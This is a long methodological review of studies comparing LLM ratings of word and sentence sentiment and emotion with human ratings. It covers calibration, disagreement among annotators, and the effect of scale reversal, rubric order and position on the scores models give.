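GPT-4o's training data may have included the published norms. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (Kello, Bruna and Thao, 2025) looked for signs of this in ratings of 390 words on 11 properties, including valence. The models were allowed to answer in decimals, so they could have repeated the published averages, but they answered mostly in whole and half numbers. Averages over ten runs came much closer to the human figures, with correlations above .9 in about half the comparisons for the newer models. This is evidence against simple copying, though having the norms in the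 training data may still have improved the models' ratings.

Memorization is less likely to explain agreement on words that the older lists don't contain. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words Unique to Singapore English* (Siew, Chang and Wong, 2025) tested 283 colloquial expressions, such as "suay" (unlucky). Ninety students in Singapore rated their valence from 1 to 9. When the prompt mentioned Singapore English, GPT-4o's modal ratings correlated with the students' ratings at .76 and its expected ratings at .78. When it didn't, the correlations were .40 and .42. Ratings from two halves of the student group correlated at .92, so noise in the students' ratings explains little of the remaining gap.

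The results for German are similar. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, compared expected ratings from the smaller GPT-4o-mini with six sets of human valence ratings. All the correlations were above .75 and most were above .8. The human sets correlated with each other above .80. An older method, which predicts ratings from the contexts in which words occur, did about as well, but it was fitted to thousands of human ratings, whereas GPT-4o-mini was given only six example words in its prompt.

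### Average ratings of sentences

Whole sentences are closer to the texts that sentiment researchers study. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten people rate the sentiment of each of 501 sentences from 1 to 7. They then collected written scores from 120 combinations of ten recent models, three prompts and four scales. After conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, a typical combination's average score for the whole set differed from the human average by only 0.07 points, and its score for a single sentence by 0.37 points. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was about .96 between the models' scores and the human averages.

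*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement on EmoBank, a collection of English sentences, each rated from 1 to 5 by five to seven people. On 2,000 of these sentences, the models' correlation with the average human valence rating ranged from .49 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to .67 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

Noise in the human averages cannot account for correlations this low. Suppose the ratings of a typical sentence have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the sentences' observed average ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.6. With five raters per sentence, a model that predicted the true averages exactly would still have a correlation of .89 with the observed averages.

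The texts probably matter more than the models, since both studies used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and it reached only .66 on EmoBank. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had an LLM write sentences that varied in sentiment, so many of them may be unusually clear. EmoBank's sentences were not written to express a given sentiment, and their average ratings cover a narrow range, which lowers the correlation even when the errors are the same size. Results on film or hotel reviews may fall between the two.

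### The shape of the scores

A correlation does not show whether the scores are spread out correctly. In the Singapore study, GPT-4o's expected ratings were much more extreme than the students' averages:

| Valence, 1 to 9 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' averages | 4.94 | 1.04 | 2.33 | 8.29 |
| GPT-4o's expected ratings | 5.30 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

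Siew and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the score where the share of expressions rated at or below it differs most between the sets. The largest difference was 29 percentage points and was highly significant. Given the standard deviations and the correlation of .78, a one-point gap between two expressions in GPT-4o's ratings corresponds to only about half a point in the students' averages.

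Martínez and colleagues also found that the distribution of GPT-4o's valence ratings differed considerably from that of human ratings. The same was true of its concreteness ratings, which were too extreme and peaked at whole numbers. Expected ratings peak this way when nearly all the probability is on one number.

Overconfidence about individual texts can also explain the extreme values. Suppose 60% of people rate a word 9, 30% rate it 8 and 10% rate it 7. The human average is 8.5. A model that puts .99 on 9 and .01 on 8 has an expected rating of 8.99, even though its most probable rating matches the most common human one. The same error pushes ratings too low at the bottom of the scale, so the model's ratings for the whole set are too spread out.

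Some models' scores instead vary too little. The standard deviations of Qwen3-8B's EmoBank scores were 0.24 to 0.34 for valence and two other dimensions, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the human averages. Because its scores stayed near the middle of the scale, they were seldom far wrong. It had the lowest average absolute error of the four models, 0.41 points compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini, even though its correlations with human ratings were lower. A researcher choosing by absolute error would therefore have picked the model that was worst at telling positive sentences from negative ones.

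Martínez and colleagues suggest using the ranks of the scores instead of their values. Their rank correlations for valence, .86 to .92, were nearly as high as the ordinary correlations. Ranks are enough for picking the hundred most positive words from a list, but they can't show whether a set of reviews is positive on the whole. That requires the calibration on human labels described earlier.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty in a model

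One annotator may label a sarcastic comment as amusement, another as annoyance and a third as neutral. Researchers call such disagreement human label variation when it reflects real differences in how people read a text rather than careless mistakes. When rating sentiment, people may also weigh praise and complaints differently, or agree about a review but use the scale differently.

Some datasets hide this variation. In DynaSent, for example, five people labelled each sentence for sentiment, but the published test file from the second round keeps only the sentences on which at least four of them agreed. Lyu and colleagues point out that this makes the file unsuitable for testing whether a model reproduces disagreement.

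*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes between two readings of the probability a model gives an answer. It can be the model's confidence that the answer is right, or the share of people who would give that answer. Classical calibration uses the first reading, and per-text calibration uses the second.

The same probabilities can be right under one interpretation and wrong under the other. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of .70 for each of 100 reviews.

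| Human labels | Confidence in the right answer | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says "positive" for 70 reviews and "negative" for 30 | Correct | Wrong for every review |
| For each review, 70% say "positive" and 30% "negative" | Too low, since the majority label is always "positive" | Correct for every review |

In the first case, the model spreads its probability across several ratings for reviews on which people agree. This could happen with unfamiliar slang. In the second, its probabilities accurately reflect human disagreement, but a test against majority labels would count it as underconfident. Fitting a correction to majority labels can therefore move the probabilities away from the human shares. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), temperatures fitted to single labels did worse in all nine settings than temperatures fitted to the full human distributions.

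Variation can also be measured by asking a model for the same rating repeatedly. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated emotional pictures and words as twenty simulated participants, at a temperature of 1. Its valence ratings of one set of pictures correlated with human ratings at .89, but its twenty answers to the same item varied significantly less than people's answers.

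Kello and colleagues tested whether a model's repeated ratings vary more for words on which people disagree more. For each word and property, they compared the standard deviation of the model's ten ratings with that of the human ratings, which came from at least 17 people per word. The correlations ranged from about 0 to .5, depending on the model and the property. However, most of the variation in the models' ratings came from the other words in the list rather than from random sampling. Each request contained 78 words in a new random order, and setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation by only 18% to 25% in the GPT models and by 4% in Gemini.

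Some of the correlation may also arise because ratings have less room to vary when their average is near an end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a text with an average rating of 1.2 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.87, while one with an average of 3 can have a standard deviation of 2. Disagreement therefore tends to be greater for texts rated near the middle, and a model could predict this pattern from the averages alone. A better test is whether the model can predict which of two texts with the same average rating people disagree about more.

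### 640,000 emotion labels and ratings

Inoshita and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets, EmoBank and GoEmotions. GoEmotions contains 58,011 Reddit comments, and three to five annotators per comment chose from 27 emotions and a neutral label. The annotators all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments, and no two shared a label for 6.3%. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 EmoBank sentences and 2,000 GoEmotions comments, oversampling comments with full agreement or none.

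The researchers estimated the distributions from repeated answers instead of token probabilities. Each model answered ten times per text at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), and the researchers pooled its 40 answers to each text into one distribution. Four models and 4,000 texts gave 640,000 answers in total. The researchers compared the pooled distributions for GoEmotions with the human labels, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms. They also tested whether the entropy of the models' distributions rose and fell with that of the human labels. For comparison, they included RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that another developer had fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

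| Model | GoEmotions, divergence | GoEmotions, entropy correlation | EmoBank, valence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .558 | .228 | .669 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .587 | .204 | .658 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .584 | .219 | .562 |
| Qwen3-8B | .453 | .235 | .486 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | .299 | .471 | – |

The entropy correlations of .20 to .24 are too weak to identify which comments people disagree about. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the correlation and produced distributions much closer to the human ones. However, based on its description, the sample could include comments from RoBERTa's training data, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

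Using only the answers at a temperature of 1 barely changed the divergence, which was then .554, .576, .568 and .454 for the four models. Pooling the temperatures therefore does not explain the poor match, although it does make a distribution narrower than the model's own, because answers at a temperature of 0 are nearly identical.

The LLMs often chose different emotions from people even when all the annotators had chosen the same one. On those comments, the divergence was .31 to .56 for the four LLMs and .10 for RoBERTa, so much of the mismatch has little to do with disagreement among annotators.

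Three of the four models chose negative labels more often than human annotators did. They overused disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points and also tended to overuse annoyance and anger. They underused neutral by 4 to 14 points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, overused neutral by 16 points and was otherwise fairly balanced.

This excess is probably due in part to the prompt, in which the models were asked to select every emotion that applied. The differences for all 28 labels add up to about 0.6 more labels per comment than the human rate for GPT-5.4-mini and about 1.0 more for Llama. Some of the extra labels were positive. Llama, for example, overused admiration by 13 points. Multiple labels also complicate the entropy results. A model that always answers "annoyance and disapproval" is perfectly consistent, but its distribution has an entropy of 1 because it is split evenly between two labels.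 This may be why GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was as high at a temperature of 0 (.216) as at a temperature of 1 (.209).

The models did best on emotions that people express with typical words. The correlation between the models' label rates and the human ones was .63 to .76 for gratitude, which often comes with "thank", and .51 to .66 for love, but only .10 to .15 for approval. In EmoBank, the models matched human ratings of valence (how positive a text is) more closely than those of arousal (how excited it makes the reader feel) or dominance (how much in control), for which the correlations were .19 to .34. Ordinary sentiment should therefore be one of the easier cases, except where it depends on irony or context.

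The divergence figures also overstate the error for sentiment. If all the annotators choose annoyance and the model always chooses anger, the divergence is 1, the maximum. If the categories were just positive, negative and neutral, it would be 0, because both emotions are negative. Inoshita and colleagues do not report results for such broad categories.

Calibration on human labels helped only a little. The table shows the divergence after three kinds of correction, each tested on comments not used to fit it. Bias correction subtracts each label's average excess.

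| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .558 | .587 | .584 | .453 |
| Temperature scaling | .546 | .562 | .572 | .449 |
| Bias correction | .505 | .559 | .518 | .487 |
| Isotonic regression | .491 | .518 | .500 | .471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for the first three models but slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B. All the corrected models were still far from RoBERTa's .299. This kind of correction adjusts how often a model uses each label, but it can't detect an emotion the model missed.

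Inoshita and colleagues note that repeated sampling is conceptually distinct from human disagreement, and they treat the pooled answers only as an approximation of the model's own distribution. Asking the model to write percentages might have worked better. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings and found that written percentages predicted disagreement significantly better, while repeated sampling was better at finding the majority label.

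### Sentiment distributions from token probabilities

The study by Lyu and colleagues addresses the question more directly, because it uses next-token probabilities and includes DynaSent, whose labels are positive, negative, neutral and mixed. To keep the sentences on which people disagreed, they made their own split of the 18,535 training sentences, with 3,707 for testing, instead of using the filtered test file. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance, calculated with natural logarithms, from the distribution of the five annotators' labels. The third column shows whichever correction of the output did best on the test sentences, so its figures are slightly optimistic. The last column shows the results of their hidden-state method.

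| Model | Raw | Best correction of the output | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .342 | .324 | .302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .353 | .325 | .324 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .325 | .316 | .318 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .320 | .317 | .295 |

A model might give a probability of .99 to the label most annotators chose and .01 to the label the others chose. Its distance would then be .24 if the annotators split 4–1 and .38 if they split 3–2. The raw average of .342 falls between these, so it is about what a nearly certain model would score if it always found the majority label and the annotators were always divided. Since the annotators must have agreed on many sentences, the models probably also chose the wrong label fairly often.

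These figures are not comparable with those for GoEmotions, because DynaSent has 4 categories and GoEmotions has 28, and the models and readout also differ. A distance of .342 corresponds to an average base-2 divergence of at least .17, which is far below the .45 to .59 for GoEmotions.

Temperature scaling raised Qwen2.5-7B's Jensen-Shannon distance from .342 to .360, although it had lowered the average distance over all 14 benchmarks. This does not mean that the model was too cautious about sentiment, because temperature scaling also improved its Brier score from .721 to .525. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and each annotator's label, and it is much less sensitive to small probabilities than the distance is. If all five annotators choose "positive" and the model's probability for that label falls from 1 to .95, the Brier score rises from 0 to only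 .005, while the distance rises from 0 to .13. A higher temperature makes the model's mistakes less confident but puts some probability on wrong labels for easy sentences. The Brier score mostly rewards the first effect, while the distance penalises the second more heavily.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the annotators' labels reduced the distance to .269, the best result on this dataset. In one run, the hidden-state method came equally close, at .267, when trained with the Brier score instead of the usual objective. So the training objective can matter as much as the choice between these two methods.

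Part of the remaining distance comes from noise in the human labels, as on the benchmarks with three raters. If 60% of all readers would call a sentence positive and 40% mixed, a model that gave exactly these probabilities would still be at an average distance of .13 from the labels of five random readers.

DynaSent uses categories rather than a rating scale, so mistaking positive for negative is scored the same as mistaking positive for neutral. All four models are also small and about two years old.

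### Written percentages from newer models

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested newer models on two related tasks. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write the probability of each label as a percentage, then compared these percentages with a version that kept only the most likely label. On 3,575 news sentences that five people each had judged to be factual, opinion or mixed, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels (lower means closer) was .130 to .162 for the percentages and .259 to .303 for the single label. On 2,235 comments labelled for hate speech, it was .178 to .280 for the percentages and .232 to .332 for the single label.

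This comparison is a weak test on its own, because almost any spreading of probability from a single label to the others brings it closer to a divided vote. The same paper has better evidence from comparing news sentences for which a model's most likely label was the same. When the model gave that label a higher percentage, a larger share of annotators had generally chosen it too. This held for sentences that the models labeled factual or opinion, so those percentages contained some information about how people would divide. It did not hold for sentences labeled mixed, where people are perhaps most likely to disagree.

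If sentiment ratings have the same weakness, models would do worst on reviews that mix praise and complaint, where a distribution would be most useful. News sentences are not enough to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to include many mixed reviews in a test.

### How few annotators blur the target

Most of these datasets have three to seven annotators per text, which is too few to show how opinion divides on any one of them. If a share $p$ of all readers would give a text a certain rating, the share among $n$ random annotators has a standard error of

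$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share of a rating is .4 and there are five annotators, the standard error of the observed share is about .22, so observed shares of .2 and .6 are both unsurprising. There is also an 8% chance that none of the five gives that rating, in which case a model that correctly gives it a probability of .40 would seem to predict a response that nobody had.

Having few annotators also limits how well a model can seem to predict disagreement. Suppose the true standard deviations of reviews' ratings on a 1-to-5 scale average 0.8 and typically vary by 0.2 from one review to the next. The last column of the table shows the highest correlation a model could reach if it knew every true standard deviation exactly. These values are approximate and assume that ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

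| Annotators per text | Standard error of a true share of .4 | Highest correlation for the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .28 | .45 |
| 5 | .22 | .58 |
| 10 | .15 | .73 |
| 20 | .11 | .84 |
| 50 | .07 | .93 |

An observed correlation of .23 with five annotators could therefore reflect a true correlation of about .40, which is much higher, though still weak. The calculation applies to ratings, so it gives only a rough estimate of how far noise lowered the entropy correlations for GoEmotions.

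This problem affects averages over many texts less, because the errors for individual texts largely cancel out. Three annotators per text can be enough to estimate how often people give each rating across 1,000 reviews, but not to judge whether the model has the right distribution for a single review.

### What would settle the question for 1-to-5 ratings

Existing data could provide a provisional answer. Twenty people rated each of the movie reviews published with VADER, an older sentiment program that scores texts with a word list. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes the set as 10,605 reviews rated from -4 to 4. A researcher could have an open-weight model rate the reviews from 1 to 9, to avoid the separate token for the minus sign, and compare its rating distributions with the 20 human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 501 sentences, with ten ratings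 each from 1 to 7, could serve as a second test. However, the VADER data have been public for more than a decade, so models may have seen them in training, and ratings may be distributed differently on a nine-point scale than on a five-point one.

The experiment proposed earlier, with about 50 annotators per review, could provide the data for a decisive test if the reviews are new and the annotators see the same 1-to-5 scale and wording as the model. Covering 500 reviews would take 25,000 ratings, or about 104 hours of work at 15 seconds per rating. At the £9.95 an hour that Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid, this would cost roughly £1,000 before fees.

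Researchers should first compare the model's distribution with a simple rule that predicts the human distribution from the model's average rating alone. To build the rule, they would sort a separate set of reviews by the model's average rating and record how people's ratings are typically distributed at each level. If the model's full distribution is no closer to the annotators' than the rule's prediction is, its spread adds no information beyond its average.

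The second comparison should split each review's 50 annotators into two random groups of 25 and measure the Wasserstein distance between them, which shows how much two samples of the same opinions usually differ. A model that output the true distribution would, on average, be closer to each group than the groups are to each other, because its probabilities contain no sampling noise. If a model's distance from one group is much larger than the distance between the groups, its distributions don't match human opinion, even if its average ratings correlate well with human averages.

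Having some annotators rate the same reviews again a few weeks later would also help. The human coders in one of the datasets that Licht used did this for political speeches. If people often change their own ratings, part of the spread comes from their inconsistency rather than from disagreement between people. A rating distribution that matches the total spread would then describe how a random reader responds on a random day, and researchers should not interpret all of its spread as disagreement.

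## Do ratings follow the text or the numbers on the scale?

Ratings mostly follow the text, but the numbers on the scale also affect them. When researchers keep the wording of a rubric but reverse its numbers, most LLM raters change more of their scores than when they rate the same texts again with the original rubric. The effect varies greatly between models. It may be smaller for sentiment than for many other tasks, but no study has reversed a sentiment scale and read the token probabilities.

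### How a preference for a digit enters the probabilities

A model with a scale bias favours certain numbers or positions on the scale whatever the text is about. The simplest way to describe this is to split the logit of each rating into two parts:

$$z_k(x) = c_k(x) + b_k$$

Here $c_k(x)$ reflects how well the meaning of rating $k$ fits the text $x$, and $b_k$ is the preference for the digit $k$. Adding $b_k$ to a logit multiplies that rating's probability by $e^{b_k}$ before rescaling. If the other preferences are zero, a $b_4$ of 0.69 doubles the odds of a 4 against any other rating, whatever the text.

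This bias barely changes the ratings of clear texts. If a model would otherwise give 5 a probability of .98 and 4 a probability of .02, the expected rating falls only from 4.98 to 4.96. But if the model would otherwise split its probability evenly between 3 and 4, the expected rating rises from 3.50 to 3.67. Scale bias therefore matters most for ambiguous texts, where a graded score is also most useful.

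Some of these preferences seem to come from instruction tuning and the training on human preferences that usually follows it. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had four open-weight models rate translations from 0 to 9, both before and after this training. The trained versions' scores clustered around 8, even for language pairs whose human scores were distributed very differently. Models with more concentrated scores tended to agree less with people. Even so, the trained versions' scores correlated better with human scores in 24 of 28 comparisons.

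The models' many ratings of 8 could reflect a tendency to choose that digit or a tendency to judge translations as good but not perfect. Reversing the scale can distinguish these explanations.

### A reversal example on a sentiment scale

On a reversed sentiment scale, 1 means very positive and 5 means very negative. Subtracting each score from 6 converts it to the usual scale, so a model that follows only the meaning of the labels should then have the same rating whichever scale it used.

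Suppose a model rates a mildly positive hotel review with a bias that doubles the odds of the digit 4. This bias favours "positive" on the usual scale and "negative" on the reversed one. The table shows the probability of each meaning.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the preference | .020 | .080 | .300 | .450 | .150 | 3.63 |
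| Usual scale | .014 | .055 | .207 | .621 | .103 | 3.74 |
| Reversed scale, remapped | .019 | .148 | .278 | .417 | .139 | 3.51 |
| Average of both directions | .016 | .102 | .242 | .519 | .121 | 3.63 |

The expected ratings differ by 0.24 points, and their average is almost exactly what the model would have given without the preference. But "positive" is the most likely rating on both scales, so the model writes 4 on the usual scale and 2 on the reversed one. The 2 becomes 4 after remapping, so comparing only the written scores would show no bias here. On a review where two ratings are nearly tied, a tiny preference could change the written score by a whole point.

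### Thirty-five reversal tests

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) applies this test to written scores. Seven models scored each text with the original rubric, with the reversed rubric, and with the original rubric again. The third pass is needed because models don't always repeat their scores, even at a temperature of 0. The excess disagreement is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversal}}$$

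where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same when the model repeats the original task, and $A_{\text{reversal}}$ is the share that stay the same after reversal and remapping. Kim and colleagues treat an excess of more than two percentage points as a violation.

The five benchmarks contain news summaries (SummEval), chatbot answers with a separate rubric for each task (BiGGen Bench), conversations (MT-Bench), answers that are verifiably right or wrong (JudgeBench), and answers that differ in helpfulness or safety (RewardBench). The table gives the excess disagreement in percentage points.

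| Model | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| gpt-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

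The excess was above the threshold in 30 of the 35 cases, and in 25 of those its confidence interval also excluded zero. MT-Bench's figures are not comparable with the others because it used a ten-point scale, on which exact matches are rarer. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks, so increasing model size alone does not solve the problem.

In an extra check, reversing the scale changed gpt-4o-mini's judgements more often than repeating the same scale did. On 1,413 SummEval ratings, the model gave the same score 90% of the time when it repeated the original scale and 87% of the time when it repeated the reversed one, but its scores on the two scales agreed only 65% of the time.

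On SummEval, Gemma kept 81% of its scores and gpt-5.4 kept 82% after the scale was reversed. On a repeat without the reversal, Gemma kept 98% and gpt-5.4 only 86%. Reversal therefore explains much more of Gemma's disagreement than of gpt-5.4's, which the reversal results alone would not have shown.

Most models had their smallest excess on SummEval's consistency ratings, for which they compare the summary with the article. Coherence and relevance ratings, which depend more on an overall impression, usually had a larger excess. Sentiment also depends on an overall impression, but the words that express it are often plain, so this pattern doesn't predict how large the excess would be on a sentiment scale.

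Excess disagreement could come from a preference for certain digits or from a slip into the usual convention that higher numbers are better. In a slip, the model outputs 5 for a very positive review even though the reversed rubric assigns it 1. Neutral texts can help distinguish the two faults because 3 is the midpoint of both scales. A slip leaves a neutral text at 3, but a strong preference for 4 can produce a 4 on both scales, and the 4 on the reversed scale becomes a 2 after remapping.

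Reversing the scale also can't detect some preferences for particular numbers. A preference for 3 has the same effect whichever way the scale runs, and so does an equal preference for 2 and 4. A model that avoids both ends of the scale could therefore pass the test.

### The same test on token probabilities

The models in this study wrote their reasoning before the score. To test the rating distribution itself, a researcher would ask for the digit first and read its probabilities in both directions. If $p_k$ is the probability of the digit $k$ on the usual scale and $r_k$ its probability on the reversed one, the bias can be estimated with

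$$d_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{p_3} - \ln\frac{r_{6-k}}{r_3}$$

Under the simple model above, the text's contribution cancels, so $d_k$ equals $b_k - b_{6-k}$, the preference for the digit $k$ over $6-k$. In the hotel example, $d_4$ is $\ln(.621/.207) - \ln(.417/.278)$, or 0.69, which matches the preference built into the example.

Computing $d_k$ for several hundred reviews would also test the simple model. If the values are about the same for every review, the LLM has a fixed preference for certain digits. If they grow with the strength of the sentiment, the LLM is more likely to be confusing the direction of the scale.

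Reading the probabilities twice from an identical prompt gives nearly identical results, so with a repeat as the baseline, even a trivial difference after reversing the scale would look like bias. A better baseline is a harmless edit to the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. The researcher can then check whether the Wasserstein distance between the two directions of the scale is larger than the distance between two such versions of the same scale. Neither comparison means much if the five digits hold little of the total probability in one direction.

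### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

A rubric can also change without any change in what the numbers mean. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 5,421 answers from four benchmarks. It compared scores from altered prompts with scores from an ordinary rubric, listed from 1 to 5 and given without a reference answer. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of scores that changed across all models and benchmarks.

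| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | 20–24% | 20–46% |
| Rubric in random order | 19–28% | 19–39% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18–20% | 18–37% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16–23% | 16–52% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 added | 46% | 35–49% |

These figures overstate the effect because they include scores that would have changed anyway, and the unchanged prompt was not rerun to measure how many. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used different models and tasks, up to 36% of scores changed when the same prompt was repeated. Most changes were also small. With the rubric listed from 5 to 1, 24% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench changed, by an average of 1.2 points.

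Changing the rubric's order sometimes improved agreement with human ratings. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings rose from .567 to .584 with the descending order and to .595 with the random order. Qwen3-8B's rose from .509 to .522 with the descending order but fell to .483 with the random order. The usual order therefore can't be assumed to be neutral, and an alternative that helps one model may hurt another.

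Reference answers, which responded to the same request as the answer being rated, had the strongest effect. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, several models tended to give the rated answer a similar score. A reference with the top score gave the best agreement with people, but it also showed the models what a good answer looks like. When Li and colleagues evaluated a financial advice assistant, adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted even the scores of unrelated answers. A single review rated 4 in a sentiment prompt could likewise shift the ratings of other reviews.

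### Positions in the list

Shuffling the scores in a rubric shows whether their position affects which one a model chooses. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six open-weight models rated each text using ten arrangements of a five-point rubric, with every score appearing twice in each position. If position had no effect, a model should choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

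On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last position, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often (20.3% first, 21.1% last). The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, and no single order of the options avoids it for all of them.

Averaging the ten arrangements gave a higher correlation with human ratings than repeating the usual order ten times in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never a clearly lower one. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten carefully balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by a third.

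The order also affected which of four candidate answers was rated highest. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts when Xu and colleagues replaced the rating from the usual order with the average over ten arrangements. Some of these changes probably happened because averaging breaks ties.

When the models rated stories or summaries on four to six criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in a criterion's average was 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Researchers who want separate ratings of how positive and how negative a review is should therefore use separate prompts or vary the order of the ratings.

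### Sixteen scales for the same reviews

The closest evidence on sentiment comes from Jo and colleagues, who had five recent models rate 5,000 film reviews for sentiment, 5,000 online comments for toxicity and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning. Each of the 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, ran either from a negative number to a positive one or only through non-negative numbers, and allowed either decimals or only whole numbers. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect.

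Changing one feature moved 8% to 10% of the film reviews between the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Sentiment was the most stable of the three. These shares include ordinary inconsistency between runs, and some movement is unavoidable. For example, a review that a model would place at .65 has to move to .5 or 1 on a three-point scale.

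Detailed rubrics did not make the scores more stable. On average, sensitivity with a rubric was within .007 of sensitivity without one, so the vagueness of the simple prompts does not fully explain the instability.

People respond to the numbers on a scale too. In a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from -5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the verbal labels were the same. A comparison of LLM and human ratings should therefore use the same numbers for both, because a difference between the scales can otherwise look like a difference between the model and the annotators.

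### Avoidance of the extremes

Some models use the ends of a scale too rarely. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues studied this in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), using a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock. Clinical scores run from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings for each score except 0, for which only 97 were available. These nearly equal numbers make errors at the ends of the scale easy to see.

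GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best image model trained on this task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0. Of the 100 drawings with a true score of 5, it gave a 5 to only 22 and a 4 to 60. Models from Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern more strongly.

At the ends of the scale, errors can only go towards the centre, so any imperfect rater will seem to avoid the extremes to some degree. The trained image model is therefore a fairer standard. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's ratings and 25.6% of the image model's, so GPT-5 had an additional tendency to avoid the extremes.

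Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognize top drawings, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a true score of 4. This seems to be evidence against their claim. If GPT-5 gave 5s about equally often to drawings that deserved a 4 and to those that deserved a 5, it may not have distinguished between them. The low end is better evidence of avoidance. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings with a true score of 0 but to only two with a true score of 1, so it could tell them apart, but its standard for giving the lowest score was too strict.

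Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%, but the share of correct 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms reduced the share of correct 5s to 5%, so caution about medical judgements does not explain the pattern.

LLM raters don't always avoid the extremes of a scale. GPT-4o's ratings of Singapore English expressions were more extreme than the students' averages, and LLMs often rate chatbot answers near the top of the scale. A model that avoids the extremes when rating clock drawings, which are images scored by strict clinical criteria, may not avoid them when rating a very negative review. Testing it on equal numbers of reviews at each level of human-rated sentiment would show whether it does.

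### Corrections that need no human labels

One way to estimate a model's preferences is to give it no text to rate. In contextual calibration, the researcher replaces the text with an empty input such as "N/A" and divides the model's usual probabilities by the ones it gives there:

$$\tilde p_k \propto \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\text{empty})}$$

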